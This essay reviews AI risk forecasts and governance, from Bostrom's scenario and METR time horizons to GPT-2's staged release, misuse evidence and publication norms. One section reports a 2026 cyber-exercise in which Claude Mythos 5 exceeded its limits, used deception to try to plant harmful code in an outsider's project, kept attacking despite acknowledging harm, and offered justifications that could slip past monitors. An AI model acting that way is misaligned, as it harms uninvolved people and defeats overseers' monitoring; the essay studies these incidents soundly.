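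Some critics went further and rejected the whole scenario. In *Import AI 375*, a 2024 issue of his newsletter, Clark replied to three objections from Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance. Mueller thought that a single machine able to do everything made no sense, and Clark answered that companies with tens of billions of dollars were trying to build one. Mueller also thought that people were projecting human drives onto machines that do not evolve. Clark replied that people were already retraining published models and that an AI system might come to retrain itself. To Mueller's objection that an AI would need a body or weapons to threaten humanity, Clark responded that the Stuxnet virus had shown that software could act on physical equipment. Mueller's point about human drives was the best of the three when applied to models trained only to predict, but it became weaker as developers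 began to train models for results.

### How predictors became agents

From 2024, developers applied reinforcement learning on a much larger scale to problems whose answers a program can check, such as calculations or code that must pass tests. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning and then an answer, which the program scores. This training rewards the outcome, regardless of the words the model used to reach it. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability began to rise faster at about the time these "reasoning models" appeared, but warned that the speed-up might not extend to tasks whose results are hard to check.

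Tools then let the models act on the world through text. The model writes a command, an ordinary program runs it and returns the result as text, and the model uses that result to write its next command. When the record of the work grows too long, the model writes a summary and continues from that. The network still produces one token at a time, but the system as a whole pursues a goal for hours, corrects its errors and tries another route when one fails.

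METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures this persistence as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes on half of its attempts. METR's earlier estimates were about 2 seconds for GPT-2, 9 seconds for GPT-3 and 4 minutes for GPT-4. By February 2026 the best model's time horizon was about 14 and a half hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements that November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months, and the update, which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, shows some abilities still improving exponentially.

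METR's tasks are mostly in software, and several people have questioned how much they show. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for more uncertainty in how long people take. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Models also show weak judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with figures from real work inside two AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

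Naam's comparison is a serious objection to forecasts that extend METR's trend line, but it doesn't show that current models are like those of 2022. Even a model with a time horizon of an hour in real work takes a goal and acts on it over many steps, which GPT-3 did not do.

### A test that spilled into the real world

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a security exercise in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run it used deception to try to get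 harmful code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 attacked an outsider as a means to an ordinary assigned end, a small example of the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the model had simply misunderstood, since it had often stated in its written reasoning that its target was part of the simulation. The investigators replayed the situation with simulated tools and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. When they asked the model directly, it increasingly acknowledged that an attack would harm a real person, but when they let it continue the task, it attacked as often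 as before. Even after they added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

Järviniemi and colleagues describe this as a kind of motivated reasoning, in which the model uses bad arguments to justify continuing the task. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked even though they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. A misunderstanding alone would not produce that pattern. The researchers suggest that the model's training in good conduct may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they had too little information about the training to test this. They also removed normal protections and chose situations close to the original incident, so their attack rates are weak evidence of how often models behave this way in everyday use.

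### Judging the four claims

The proposals that governance researchers and laboratories drew from Bostrom's picture relied on different parts of it, and the parts have fared differently.

| Claim | Proposals that relied on it | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Put research into aligning AI's aims first; prefer bounded services to open-ended agents | Reversed, in a weaker form |
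| A single winner | Merge rival projects; help the leader instead of racing it; keep capabilities secret | Overtaken so far |
| Suddenness | Have plans and institutions ready before the decisive months | Overtaken so far |
| Concealment | Do not trust good behaviour in tests; monitor and inspect systems | Reversed, in a weaker form |

The prediction that AI would be goal-directed looked wrong in 2022 and right by 2026, but present agents differ from the machine Bostrom described, which keeps one final goal and protects it from change. Mythos 5 took its goal from the exercise, and nothing in the investigation suggests that it kept the goal afterwards. Drexler could fairly call that a bounded task, but the incident counts against his hope that bounded tasks would keep behaviour within bounds, because a few hours of work on a narrow problem came to involve a stranger's software. The case for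 alignment research is stronger than it was in 2022 and no longer depends on superintelligence.

No single winner has appeared. Several companies sell models of similar ability, and the race has had no clear end so far, which weakens proposals that assume one. For example, OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that the company would stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start assisting it if that rival came close to AGI first. That promise is hard to apply when several rivals are equally close and each release leads to another. Merging projects is also risky, because a merged project with no competitor would have the unchecked position that Bostrom worried about. In 2024 Clark came to favour a few policies that would be good in any future over policies designed for a particular one, partly because governments rarely give back powers.

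The race model's account of competitive pressure has held up better than its assumption that the race has a finish line. Developers publish their test scores, so their situation is close to the model's case in which every team knows the others' capabilities. A company that releases a slightly weaker but safer AI system can still earn money, so it loses less from one careful decision than the race model assumes, but it faces the same decision again a few months later.

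The verdict on suddenness is the least secure of the four. Progress from GPT-2 onwards came in visible steps, so governments that paid attention had years of warning. However, Bostrom's explosion begins only when machines can do most of the work of AI research, and there are signs that this stage is near. Evaluators had unusual access to the company for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, summarise its finding that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can replace a company's whole human research staff in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating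 AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A doubled pace also does not have to compound, since research needs judgement as well as code, and models did worst on judgement in METR's tests. If the acceleration continues, though, it could also make a single winner plausible again. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and works at twice the historical pace while its rival works at the old one. After a year, its lead has grown to eighteen months' worth of progress. If the rival speeds up equally, the lead stays at six months' worth.

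Concealment returned as a concern along with goals. Mythos 5 wrote out its plan in readable text, which had seemed to make models easy to supervise, but Järviniemi and colleagues warn that motivated reasoning can make misbehaviour harder for monitors to catch. They cite Anthropic's earlier analysis of a different incident, in which the company's monitoring would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did because the model's false justifications made its actions look acceptable. They also found that recent Anthropic models were more likely to recognise that they might be in a test of their conduct, and that models which recognised this generally did not attack. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of part of the study because it recognised simulations too often for its results to be informative. Evaluators therefore face the practical problem Bostrom described, since they cannot tell from good behaviour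 in a test how the same model will behave outside one. However, none of this shows a model waiting to strike later, as in the treacherous turn.

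## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 and the misuse it feared

Some of the researchers who took seriously Bostrom's scenario of a machine with its own aims were also studying the danger that people would use AI to pursue harmful aims more easily. OpenAI cited such misuse when it withheld the full GPT-2 in February 2019. Its staff thought that a program able to write fluent prose might help people deceive others on a large scale, and they wanted AI researchers to practise caution while the stakes were low.

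### The 2018 forecast

A year earlier, in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), 26 researchers had described the misuse they expected. Their forecast covered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, so it ran until early 2023. The researchers included Clark, Dafoe, Toner and Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic.

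Brundage and colleagues' main argument was about the cost of labour. A fraudster can send one clumsy email to a million addresses, or study a single person and write a message that person is likely to believe. The tailored approach, known as spear phishing, works better but takes far more effort per victim. A program that did the research and writing would remove this trade-off, so more people could attack, more often, and could pick victims who had not been worth the trouble before. They expected propaganda to change in the same way. They worried most about authoritarian states, but thought democracies might also find it harder to sustain truthful public debate.

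Brundage and colleagues gave written text little attention. They mentioned it alongside fake images and audio, and illustrated AI's progress with computer-generated faces. They also noted that researchers often reproduce new algorithms within days or weeks, which would make it hard to limit the algorithms' spread. They asked whether AI researchers should sometimes delay publishing a finding, or never publish it, and left the question open.

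### The announcement and its critics

In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, Shevlane reconstructs how OpenAI came to release GPT-2 in stages. Staff experimented with the model during 2018, and some people advised against releasing it before the US midterm elections that November. A senior staff member, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered being in an airport that winter, using the model to generate fake news about Brexit, and being startled by how good it was. Google hastened the decision in January 2019, when its researchers described a related model and listed long, realistic articles among its exciting uses. Cameron and others concluded that Google would soon publish something similar to GPT-2 without a warning, and that OpenAI should speak first.

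OpenAI had another motive besides fear of misuse. Cameron and a colleague on the policy team both told Shevlane that the staged release was partly symbolic. Cameron expected publication norms to matter a great deal in about five years, and thought researchers had to start changing them while the effort still looked like "a big joke".

In its announcement of GPT-2, OpenAI listed four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam or phishing. It published a technical paper and the smallest of its four models, but withheld the three larger models, the training text and the training code. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give others time to discuss what such systems might do.

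On the day of the announcement, Clark told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI was behaving like a lawnmower manufacturer that opens its press campaign by admitting the mower leaks a little oil. CSET observed that many machine-learning researchers instead saw a bid for publicity and a blow to academic openness, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt at a new norm, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky.

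One of them pointed out on Twitter that GPT-2 had improved on the previous best perplexity for a set of Wikipedia articles by only 0.8, and joked that this must be what made it dangerous. Shevlane thought the joke pointed to a real difficulty. To justify withholding a model, a developer must identify a risky ability that is not yet widely available, but AI advances in small steps spread over many papers. Claiming that a model is newly dangerous also implies that it is newly powerful, so rival researchers take the claim as a boast.

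Other critics resented that journalists had tried the model before researchers could. An assistant professor at New York University expected that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results within a month or two, in which case withholding them would achieve little. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), which appeared on the fast.ai website the next day, argued for release but did not claim to settle whether OpenAI had been wrong. It agreed with Brundage and colleagues that judging misuse takes people from several disciplines. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

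### Four releases and the partner studies

In May 2019 OpenAI gave its policy a name, staged release, and explained the procedure. It would publish larger and larger versions of the model, and between releases it would study how people used the last one. The model with 124 million parameters had come out in February. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion followed in May, August and November. (OpenAI at first counted the two smallest as 117 and 345 million.)

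Four university groups received early access to the larger models under contract. Cornell researchers tested whether people believed the output. OpenAI reported in August that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. Someone had picked out some of the better samples, as a propagandist would. Terrorism specialists at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and found that it could produce propaganda for each cause. A group in Oregon studied the model's biases, and one in Texas studied how easily software could recognise its writing.

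Researchers at Cornell also asked readers to give text from three sizes of the model a credibility score out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI treated the small size of the last increase as a reason to release the largest model. But a developer that compares each release only with the previous one can approve any total increase in risk, as long as each step is small enough.

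OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the largest model's output, but judged that this was not enough to rely on. To see why, suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and a detector is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds. It catches 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 posts by real people, so about five out of six flagged posts are flagged wrongly. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it would catch 9,990 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 990 others. OpenAI had said in August that a working system would probably need accuracy of 99.9 to 99.99 per cent.

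By November, OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. It said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse "so far", and admitted that it could not know of every threat.

### Why one careful developer is not enough

Staged release delays misuse only if nobody else publishes an equivalent model in the meantime. Suppose that n groups are able to reproduce a model, and that each of them independently has a probability p of putting its version online. The chance that none of them does is

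(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 10 per cent, the probability that five groups all hold back is 59 per cent. With twenty groups it falls to 12 per cent, and with fifty to about half of 1 per cent. The formula is only a rough guide, because real groups influence one another, but it shows the two things OpenAI could hope for: that high training costs would keep n small and that persuasion would lower p.

Shevlane found the research community badly suited to both. A major AI conference in 2020 accepted over a thousand papers from nearly 500 organisations. Just over half of the papers came from universities alone, and universities have little power to stop a researcher publishing. Most of the methods behind GPT-2 were already public. OpenAI had also just made GPT-2 a very fashionable subject, and researchers build careers on papers about such subjects.

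The table lists the main releases of 2019.

| Date | Developer | What others could download |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | OpenAI | GPT-2, 124 million parameters |
| May | OpenAI | GPT-2, 355 million |
| Late May | University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI | Smaller versions of Grover, a model that writes fake news, with its training code |
| 20 August | OpenAI | GPT-2, 774 million |
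| 22 August | Two graduate students at Brown University | OpenGPT-2, 1.5 billion |
| September | Salesforce | CTRL, 1.6 billion |
| September | University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI | The largest Grover |
| 5 November | OpenAI | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |

Shevlane called staged release a partial success, estimating that it kept a model like the full GPT-2 out of malicious people's reach for about four to seven months. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so for a while the delay depended on what those groups chose to do rather than on technical difficulty.

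### The people who replicated GPT-2

Rowan Zellers, the lead developer of Grover, disagreed with OpenAI about who needed access to GPT-2. He argued that defenders could prepare only if researchers could study the strongest models. His team had trained Grover on news articles so that it could write a story to match a user's headline and web address. Readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The team also trained detectors for machine-written text. It did not at first put the largest Grover online, but Zellers emailed the model to researchers after looking them up on Google.

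Shevlane doubted that studying a dangerous tool always yields a defence. Someone would have to pay to run every post on the internet through a detector, and models might eventually write text that no detector could tell from a person's. Still, he thought OpenAI had weakened its policy by giving so few outsiders access. Zellers's team had asked for GPT-2, but OpenAI's offer was too restricted for their research, so they built their own model. The Brown students had also wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get it.

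Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, had different motives for reproducing GPT-2. He distrusted authority, suspected OpenAI of hoarding information, and thought it would be "much cooler" to build something others had called frightening. In June he announced that he had reproduced the full model and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. Clark called him and described how a government might use such a tool, citing Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy found the call informative but still planned to publish.

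A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that studies how to make superintelligent AI safe, then conceded that GPT-2 would do little harm. He argued that the important question was whether a laboratory unsure about a future, far more dangerous system could take its time without others rushing past it. Leahy changed his mind at once and kept his model private. The model later proved much weaker than the real GPT-2, so publishing it would have damaged OpenAI's plan less than people had feared. Still, his reversal shows that OpenAI's symbolic motive could persuade someone whom its warnings about misuse had not.

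Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two students at Brown, published their replication of GPT-2. They had emailed some of GPT-2's developers for technical advice and received no reply. Before releasing their language model CTRL, Salesforce's researchers consulted staff at the Partnership on AI, who gave them a list of questions to consider but did not recommend a release. CTRL let users choose a style, including that of an online forum for conspiracy theories, which countered the earlier objection that language models were too hard to control to be useful to a propagandist.

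All these projects trained their models on Google's cloud computers. Google offered researchers free time on its own AI chips, and Leahy received about $43,000 worth. Gokaslan told Shevlane that code written for one company's chips is awkward to move to another's, so every published model that ran on Google's chips brought in potential customers. Google's team asked the Brown students to release their model quietly, since Leahy's announcement had attracted too much attention. NVIDIA, a rival chip maker, published code for training a model of 8.3 billion parameters but kept the model itself. The cost of training was therefore a weaker barrier to replication than it looked, because two large companies gained from lowering it.

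Other companies cooperated. Hugging Face, an AI start-up committed to open research, declined to publish a larger model before OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 thought the danger of fake news was exaggerated but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect. Microsoft withheld a 17-billion-parameter model in early 2020, and Google withheld a chatbot. Shevlane attributed this partly to how companies are structured. They can review their researchers' papers and block publication, and they employ lawyers, policy staff and press officers who worry about the risks of publishing. Companies may have been as concerned about bad publicity as about harm to the public, but either concern was enough to delay a release.

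### Clark's reckoning and the falling price of GPT-2

Five years later, Clark wrote in his newsletter that he suspected withholding GPT-2 had provoked some of the replications, because researchers saw OpenAI break a norm and wanted to correct it. He thought fewer people would have replicated the model if OpenAI had published it. Leahy's own account supports this, and so do the motives of the Grover and Brown teams.

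The suspicion is only a limited objection to the policy, because extra replications could not have made misuse worse than immediate release would have. If OpenAI had published the full GPT-2 in February, anyone could have misused it from that day, however few copies other people made. Extra replications did harm the attempt to establish a norm, because they meant that others declined to wait in the first well-known case of a laboratory asking them to.

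Clark's second argument concerned cost. He took a public estimate that GPT-2 had cost $50,000 to train in 2019, and doubled it to be cautious. A rough calculation gave $250 for the same training in 2024, which he also doubled. The price had therefore fallen from $100,000 to $500, a factor of 200. The number of halvings h satisfies

2ʰ = 200, so h ≈ 7.6

If the price halved 7.6 times in sixty months, it halved about every eight months. Doubling both the starting and final prices would not change this rate, because their ratio would stay the same. The starting price matters more, and estimates of it varied widely. Gokaslan thought a patient developer could have trained such a model for under $10,000, while Salesforce researchers put GPT-2's cost at $250,000. If the price in 2024 was $250, the first estimate implies that it halved about every eleven months, and the second about every six.

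Clark concluded that nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in five years. That seems right for a fixed level of ability, but the newest models kept getting more expensive. GPT-3 needed over a hundred times as much computation as GPT-2, which slowed replication and gave OpenAI time to offer the model only through an online interface. Withholding a model near the frontier can still give people time to prepare, but the value of that time depends on whether anyone uses it.

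### When the misuse came

OpenAI's list of misuses included no dates, but Clark later wrote that he and his colleagues had thought the misuses were imminent. In 2024 he judged that everything on the list had happened, mostly with much better systems released far later, and that the effects had so far been smaller than he expected. The most disruptive use of language models was filling the web with low-grade text to make money, which OpenAI had not listed.

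Clark blamed his and his colleagues' habit of asking what an evil version of OpenAI could do with GPT-2, when few organisations have OpenAI's skills. Most people who want to deceive others are not engineers, and they took up language models only when products like ChatGPT made them very easy to use. He also regretted that OpenAI had supported only one of its warnings, the one about fake news, with an experiment.

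Evidence from the years between fits his account. In 2021, CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* tested GPT-3 on six tasks that a disinformation campaign needs. GPT-3 was excellent at writing many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial, with little human help. It easily imitated the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory. With a human editor, it took minutes to produce messages aimed at particular racial or religious groups. In one survey, people read five short messages against sanctions on China that GPT-3 had written and humans had selected, and the share of respondents who opposed sanctions doubled.

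CSET called automated disinformation plausible but not inevitable, since it could not know whether governments would choose to use it. It also doubted that anyone could stop a campaign by identifying machine-written text, and advised platforms to look for the fake accounts that spread it. OpenAI's struggle with its own detector also suggests that such text is hard to identify.

The actual misuse of GPT-3 was often cruder. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) described how the company had stopped hundreds of users who tried to misuse the model. OpenAI had focused its rules and monitoring on political deception, but it also found people writing spam for dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. It had assumed that long fake articles were the main danger, so it limited the length of GPT-3's output. A pilot study found that the limit hardly affected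 how often users broke the rules, and OpenAI came to think short posts that draw attention to misleading material might be worse.

These figures may miss skilled propagandists. OpenAI could monitor people who used GPT-3 through its interface, but nobody can monitor what people do with a model they have downloaded, which gives a skilled propagandist good reason to prefer one. The absence of known cases in 2019 and the crudeness of those in 2022 may therefore partly reflect who was easiest to catch.

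Even with that allowance, the premise that serious misuse was near in 2019 is best described as premature. GPT-2 could write a single article that fooled many readers, but that did not make it useful to the people OpenAI feared. The 2018 forecast was somewhat more accurate. CSET demonstrated much of the predicted capability within the forecast's five-year window, and OpenAI released ChatGPT three months before the window closed. ChatGPT was the kind of simple product Clark thought widespread misuse required.

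### Persuasion in 2026

By 2026 researchers could test the fear behind the forecasts directly by measuring how well AI changes people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, held a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They talked to either an AI system or a human persuader and could not choose which.

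The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for a children's charity as professional canvassers did.

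Hackenburg and colleagues then looked for the reason AI had beaten the debaters. AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made AI write at human speed and length, it only tied with debaters they had coached for eight hours using the AI that had beaten them. Brundage and colleagues had expected AI to free attackers from choosing between quantity and quality. In these conversations, AI's persuasiveness seems to have come mostly from quantity.

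The experiments did not test whether a propagandist could get a stranger's attention, which a real campaign must do first, because participants had already agreed to talk and stayed until the end. They also gave their final ratings straight after the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold conversations with voters. This is close to what the 2018 authors feared, but such reports do not establish how many voters change their minds.

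### The dispute over GPT-2's history

By March 2025, OpenAI had a new explanation for its handling of GPT-2 in 2019. *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, the only way to prepare is to practice by treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. The company now saw progress as continuous and believed that releasing each system teaches developers how to make the next one safe. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by thezvi, quotes the same passage with the harsher phrase "disproportionate to their apparent power", so OpenAI seems to have softened the wording.

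Brundage, who had by then left OpenAI, accused it of rewriting history, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. He said OpenAI had released GPT-2 step by step and shared what it learned each time, which was exactly the gradual approach the company now recommended. He added that many security experts had thanked it for its caution, and that none of the decision to stage the release had rested on expecting a sudden jump to AGI.

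Brundage's interview with 80,000 Hours on the day of the announcement supports his account. He criticised the idea that AI would not matter much until it suddenly mattered enormously, and said that evidence increasingly pointed to "a more sort of gradual world". When OpenAI explained in February 2019 why it was withholding the full model, it cited fake news and spam and did not mention a jump to AGI.

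OpenAI's version has some basis, however. Cameron told Shevlane that the release was partly practice for more powerful models, so OpenAI did apply more caution than GPT-2 alone called for. Practising also makes sense if progress is fast and continuous, because norms take years to change. But the evidence does not support OpenAI's explanation of why it was practising.

Brundage cared about the history because he thought OpenAI was treating GPT-2 as a case of needless alarm. On that view, anyone who wanted to delay a later model would have to produce overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and without it OpenAI would "just keep shipping". He called that a very dangerous attitude towards advanced AI. Clark, looking back at the same episode, had asked for more evidence behind warnings. Both positions are reasonable, but they conflict when a danger is new, because the best evidence about misuse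 usually comes from misuse that has already happened.

Releasing models gradually is one way to collect that evidence with little risk. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that the method works best when a developer releases models often and changes little between them. The four versions of GPT-2 met that condition, since each had two or three times as many parameters as the one before. But GPT-3, the next model, had more than a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2.

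## Rules for publishing AI papers, 2019–2021

OpenAI made its decision about GPT-2 alone, and the next laboratory with a worrying result had no rule to follow. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups tried to write one, borrowing ideas from biology and computer security. One of the world's largest AI conferences also tested its own requirement on more than 9,000 papers.

### What people disagreed about

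The Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for responsible AI, supports both sides of the argument. One principle calls for restricting publication when misuse is very likely and would endanger public health or safety. Another says that AI research should remain open to everyone. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, asked why people resolve this conflict so differently. Some treat openness as a fundamental value and may oppose any restriction. More often, they suspected, people disagree about matters that evidence could help settle:

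- Risks: is misuse a greater danger than leaving control of AI to a few rich laboratories and countries?
- Efficacy: does withholding a result achieve much if another group will soon publish it?
- Future needs: will much more dangerous systems arrive soon enough that researchers should start practising now?

Concern about future systems, rather than about GPT-2 itself, had persuaded Connor Leahy to keep his copy private.

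Whittlestone and Ovadya also listed five questions that anyone designing publication norms has to answer: what forms of release exist, when to use each, how to decide, who should take part in the decision, and who should manage and fund the process. Forms of release differ in what a developer shares, when, and with whom. For example, a laboratory could describe its method immediately, publish its code six months later, and give the trained model only to researchers it has vetted. AI researchers already made such choices, often for practical or commercial reasons, and few of them published everything needed to run their systems. Whittlestone and Ovadya therefore wanted legitimate institutions to oversee the decisions, so that laboratories could not use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves.

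Many researchers were willing to accept some restraint. In September and October 2019, just before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Of these, 59 per cent agreed that research institutions should seriously discuss the ethical implications of work before publishing it. Eighty-four per cent said that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22 per cent said that they must always share the trained model. The survey is weak evidence that researchers would have accepted a veto, because agreeing to a discussion commits researchers to little and only 17 per cent of the people contacted took part.

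### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Both sides of the GPT-2 debate borrowed arguments from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually warns its maker, waits for a fix and then publishes. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the security term for this practice. The people who published rival models drew on the same field to argue for openness.

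In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing research does more to help people cause a particular harm or prevent it. They left aside the other benefits of open science, which could justify publication even when it does more to help people cause the harm. They doubted that lessons about disclosing software flaws carry over to AI.

An attacker benefits from a publication only if they can use it and would not have found the same thing without it. If u is the chance that an attacker could use the published knowledge, and d is the chance that they would have discovered it anyway, then

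gain from publication = u − d

Suppose publishing a piece of research raises an amateur's chance of being able to misuse it from 0 to 5 per cent, a skilled criminal group's from 10 to 60 per cent, and a state agency's from 90 to 95 per cent. The criminal group gains most. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Its position depends on what is published. A new scientific idea helps highly skilled groups most, code helps less skilled ones, and a trained model helps people who could not afford to train their own.

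Defenders need more than knowledge. A remedy has to exist, and people have to be able to adopt it at a reasonable cost. Shevlane and Dafoe's examples differ widely in this respect:

| Published knowledge | What defenders can do with it |
|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | Write a repair within weeks and send it to users automatically |
| How to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key (published in 2003) | Replace the lock system, one building at a time |
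| How to make a dangerous virus | Develop a vaccine or treatment, if one is possible; HIV still has no vaccine |
| How to enrich uranium, had someone published it in the 1960s | Very little, since a centrifuge design does not help anyone build a better bunker |

They placed many misuses of AI closer to the lower rows than to the first. AI can imitate people, so it often exploits social habits, which nobody can fix with an update. Criminals once used artificial speech to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. The fraud worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit too useful to give up. Detecting such fakes would mean monitoring ordinary calls. Detectors can also help attackers. When the team behind the fake-news model Grover filtered the model's articles with its detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect.

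Large defenders such as Facebook also employ many AI researchers and might well discover the important ideas themselves, so they gain less from reading about them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They argue convincingly that publication helps defenders less in AI than in computer security. But the harm also depends on whether attackers use what is published, and few seem to have used GPT-2.

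Shevlane and Dafoe's most debatable advice was that researchers should disregard the argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. If every laboratory publishes because it expects the others to, none will hold back. But a laboratory that follows the advice alone may only delay the release of an equivalent model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

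### The Partnership on AI's six recommendations

In May 2021, after two years of workshops and consultations, the Partnership on AI published *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, which makes two practical recommendations to each of three groups.

| Group | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Individual researchers | 1. Report more in papers: the contribution and its purpose, the possible consequences, and the computing power used |
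| | 2. Make it normal to discuss the consequences of research |
| Research leaders | 3. Review possible consequences earlier in a project |
| | 4. Commend researchers who identify harmful consequences |
| Conferences and journals | 5. Have peer reviewers check whether authors have engaged with the consequences |
| | 6. Set up a separate process to review papers for risk |

Under the fifth and sixth recommendations, peer reviewers would judge how seriously an author had thought about harm, and a separate panel from several disciplines would judge the harm itself. The panel could suggest removing details, releasing the work in stages or restricting access to the code. If a conference rejected papers because of the risks they listed, authors would learn to leave out the worst risks.

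Partnership on AI also suggested that papers with larger advances should include more original reflection. Every paper that improves facial recognition raises the same worry about surveillance, so an author with a small improvement could cite an earlier discussion and focus on what the improvement adds.

Conferences and journals matter in this scheme because formal publication brings researchers jobs, grants and prestige. Partnership on AI therefore called academic publishing "a key intervention point". The other proposals of these years shared much of the premise that risky knowledge leaves laboratories in papers and code, and that the people who write them want to publish. If so, whoever controls publication can attach conditions to it.

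### Impact statements at NeurIPS

For its 2020 meeting, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) required every submission to include a section on the work's broader impact, good and bad (NeurIPS, 2020). The section did not count towards the eight-page limit. Researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that the section did not apply to them. The organisers promised not to reject any paper solely because of this section.

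In *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average statement was 169 words long, and about 10 per cent of papers effectively declined to give one. That share was 25 per cent among theory papers and 1 per cent among papers on the social aspects of machine learning. Words meaning "positive" appeared more often than words meaning "negative", by 4.6 to 3.6 per statement, though Ashurst and colleagues call this count a crude proxy. By far the longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, which discussed misuse, fairness and energy use and listed authors whose main contribution was that analysis. But OpenAI already had a policy team, so it might have written much of this without the rule.

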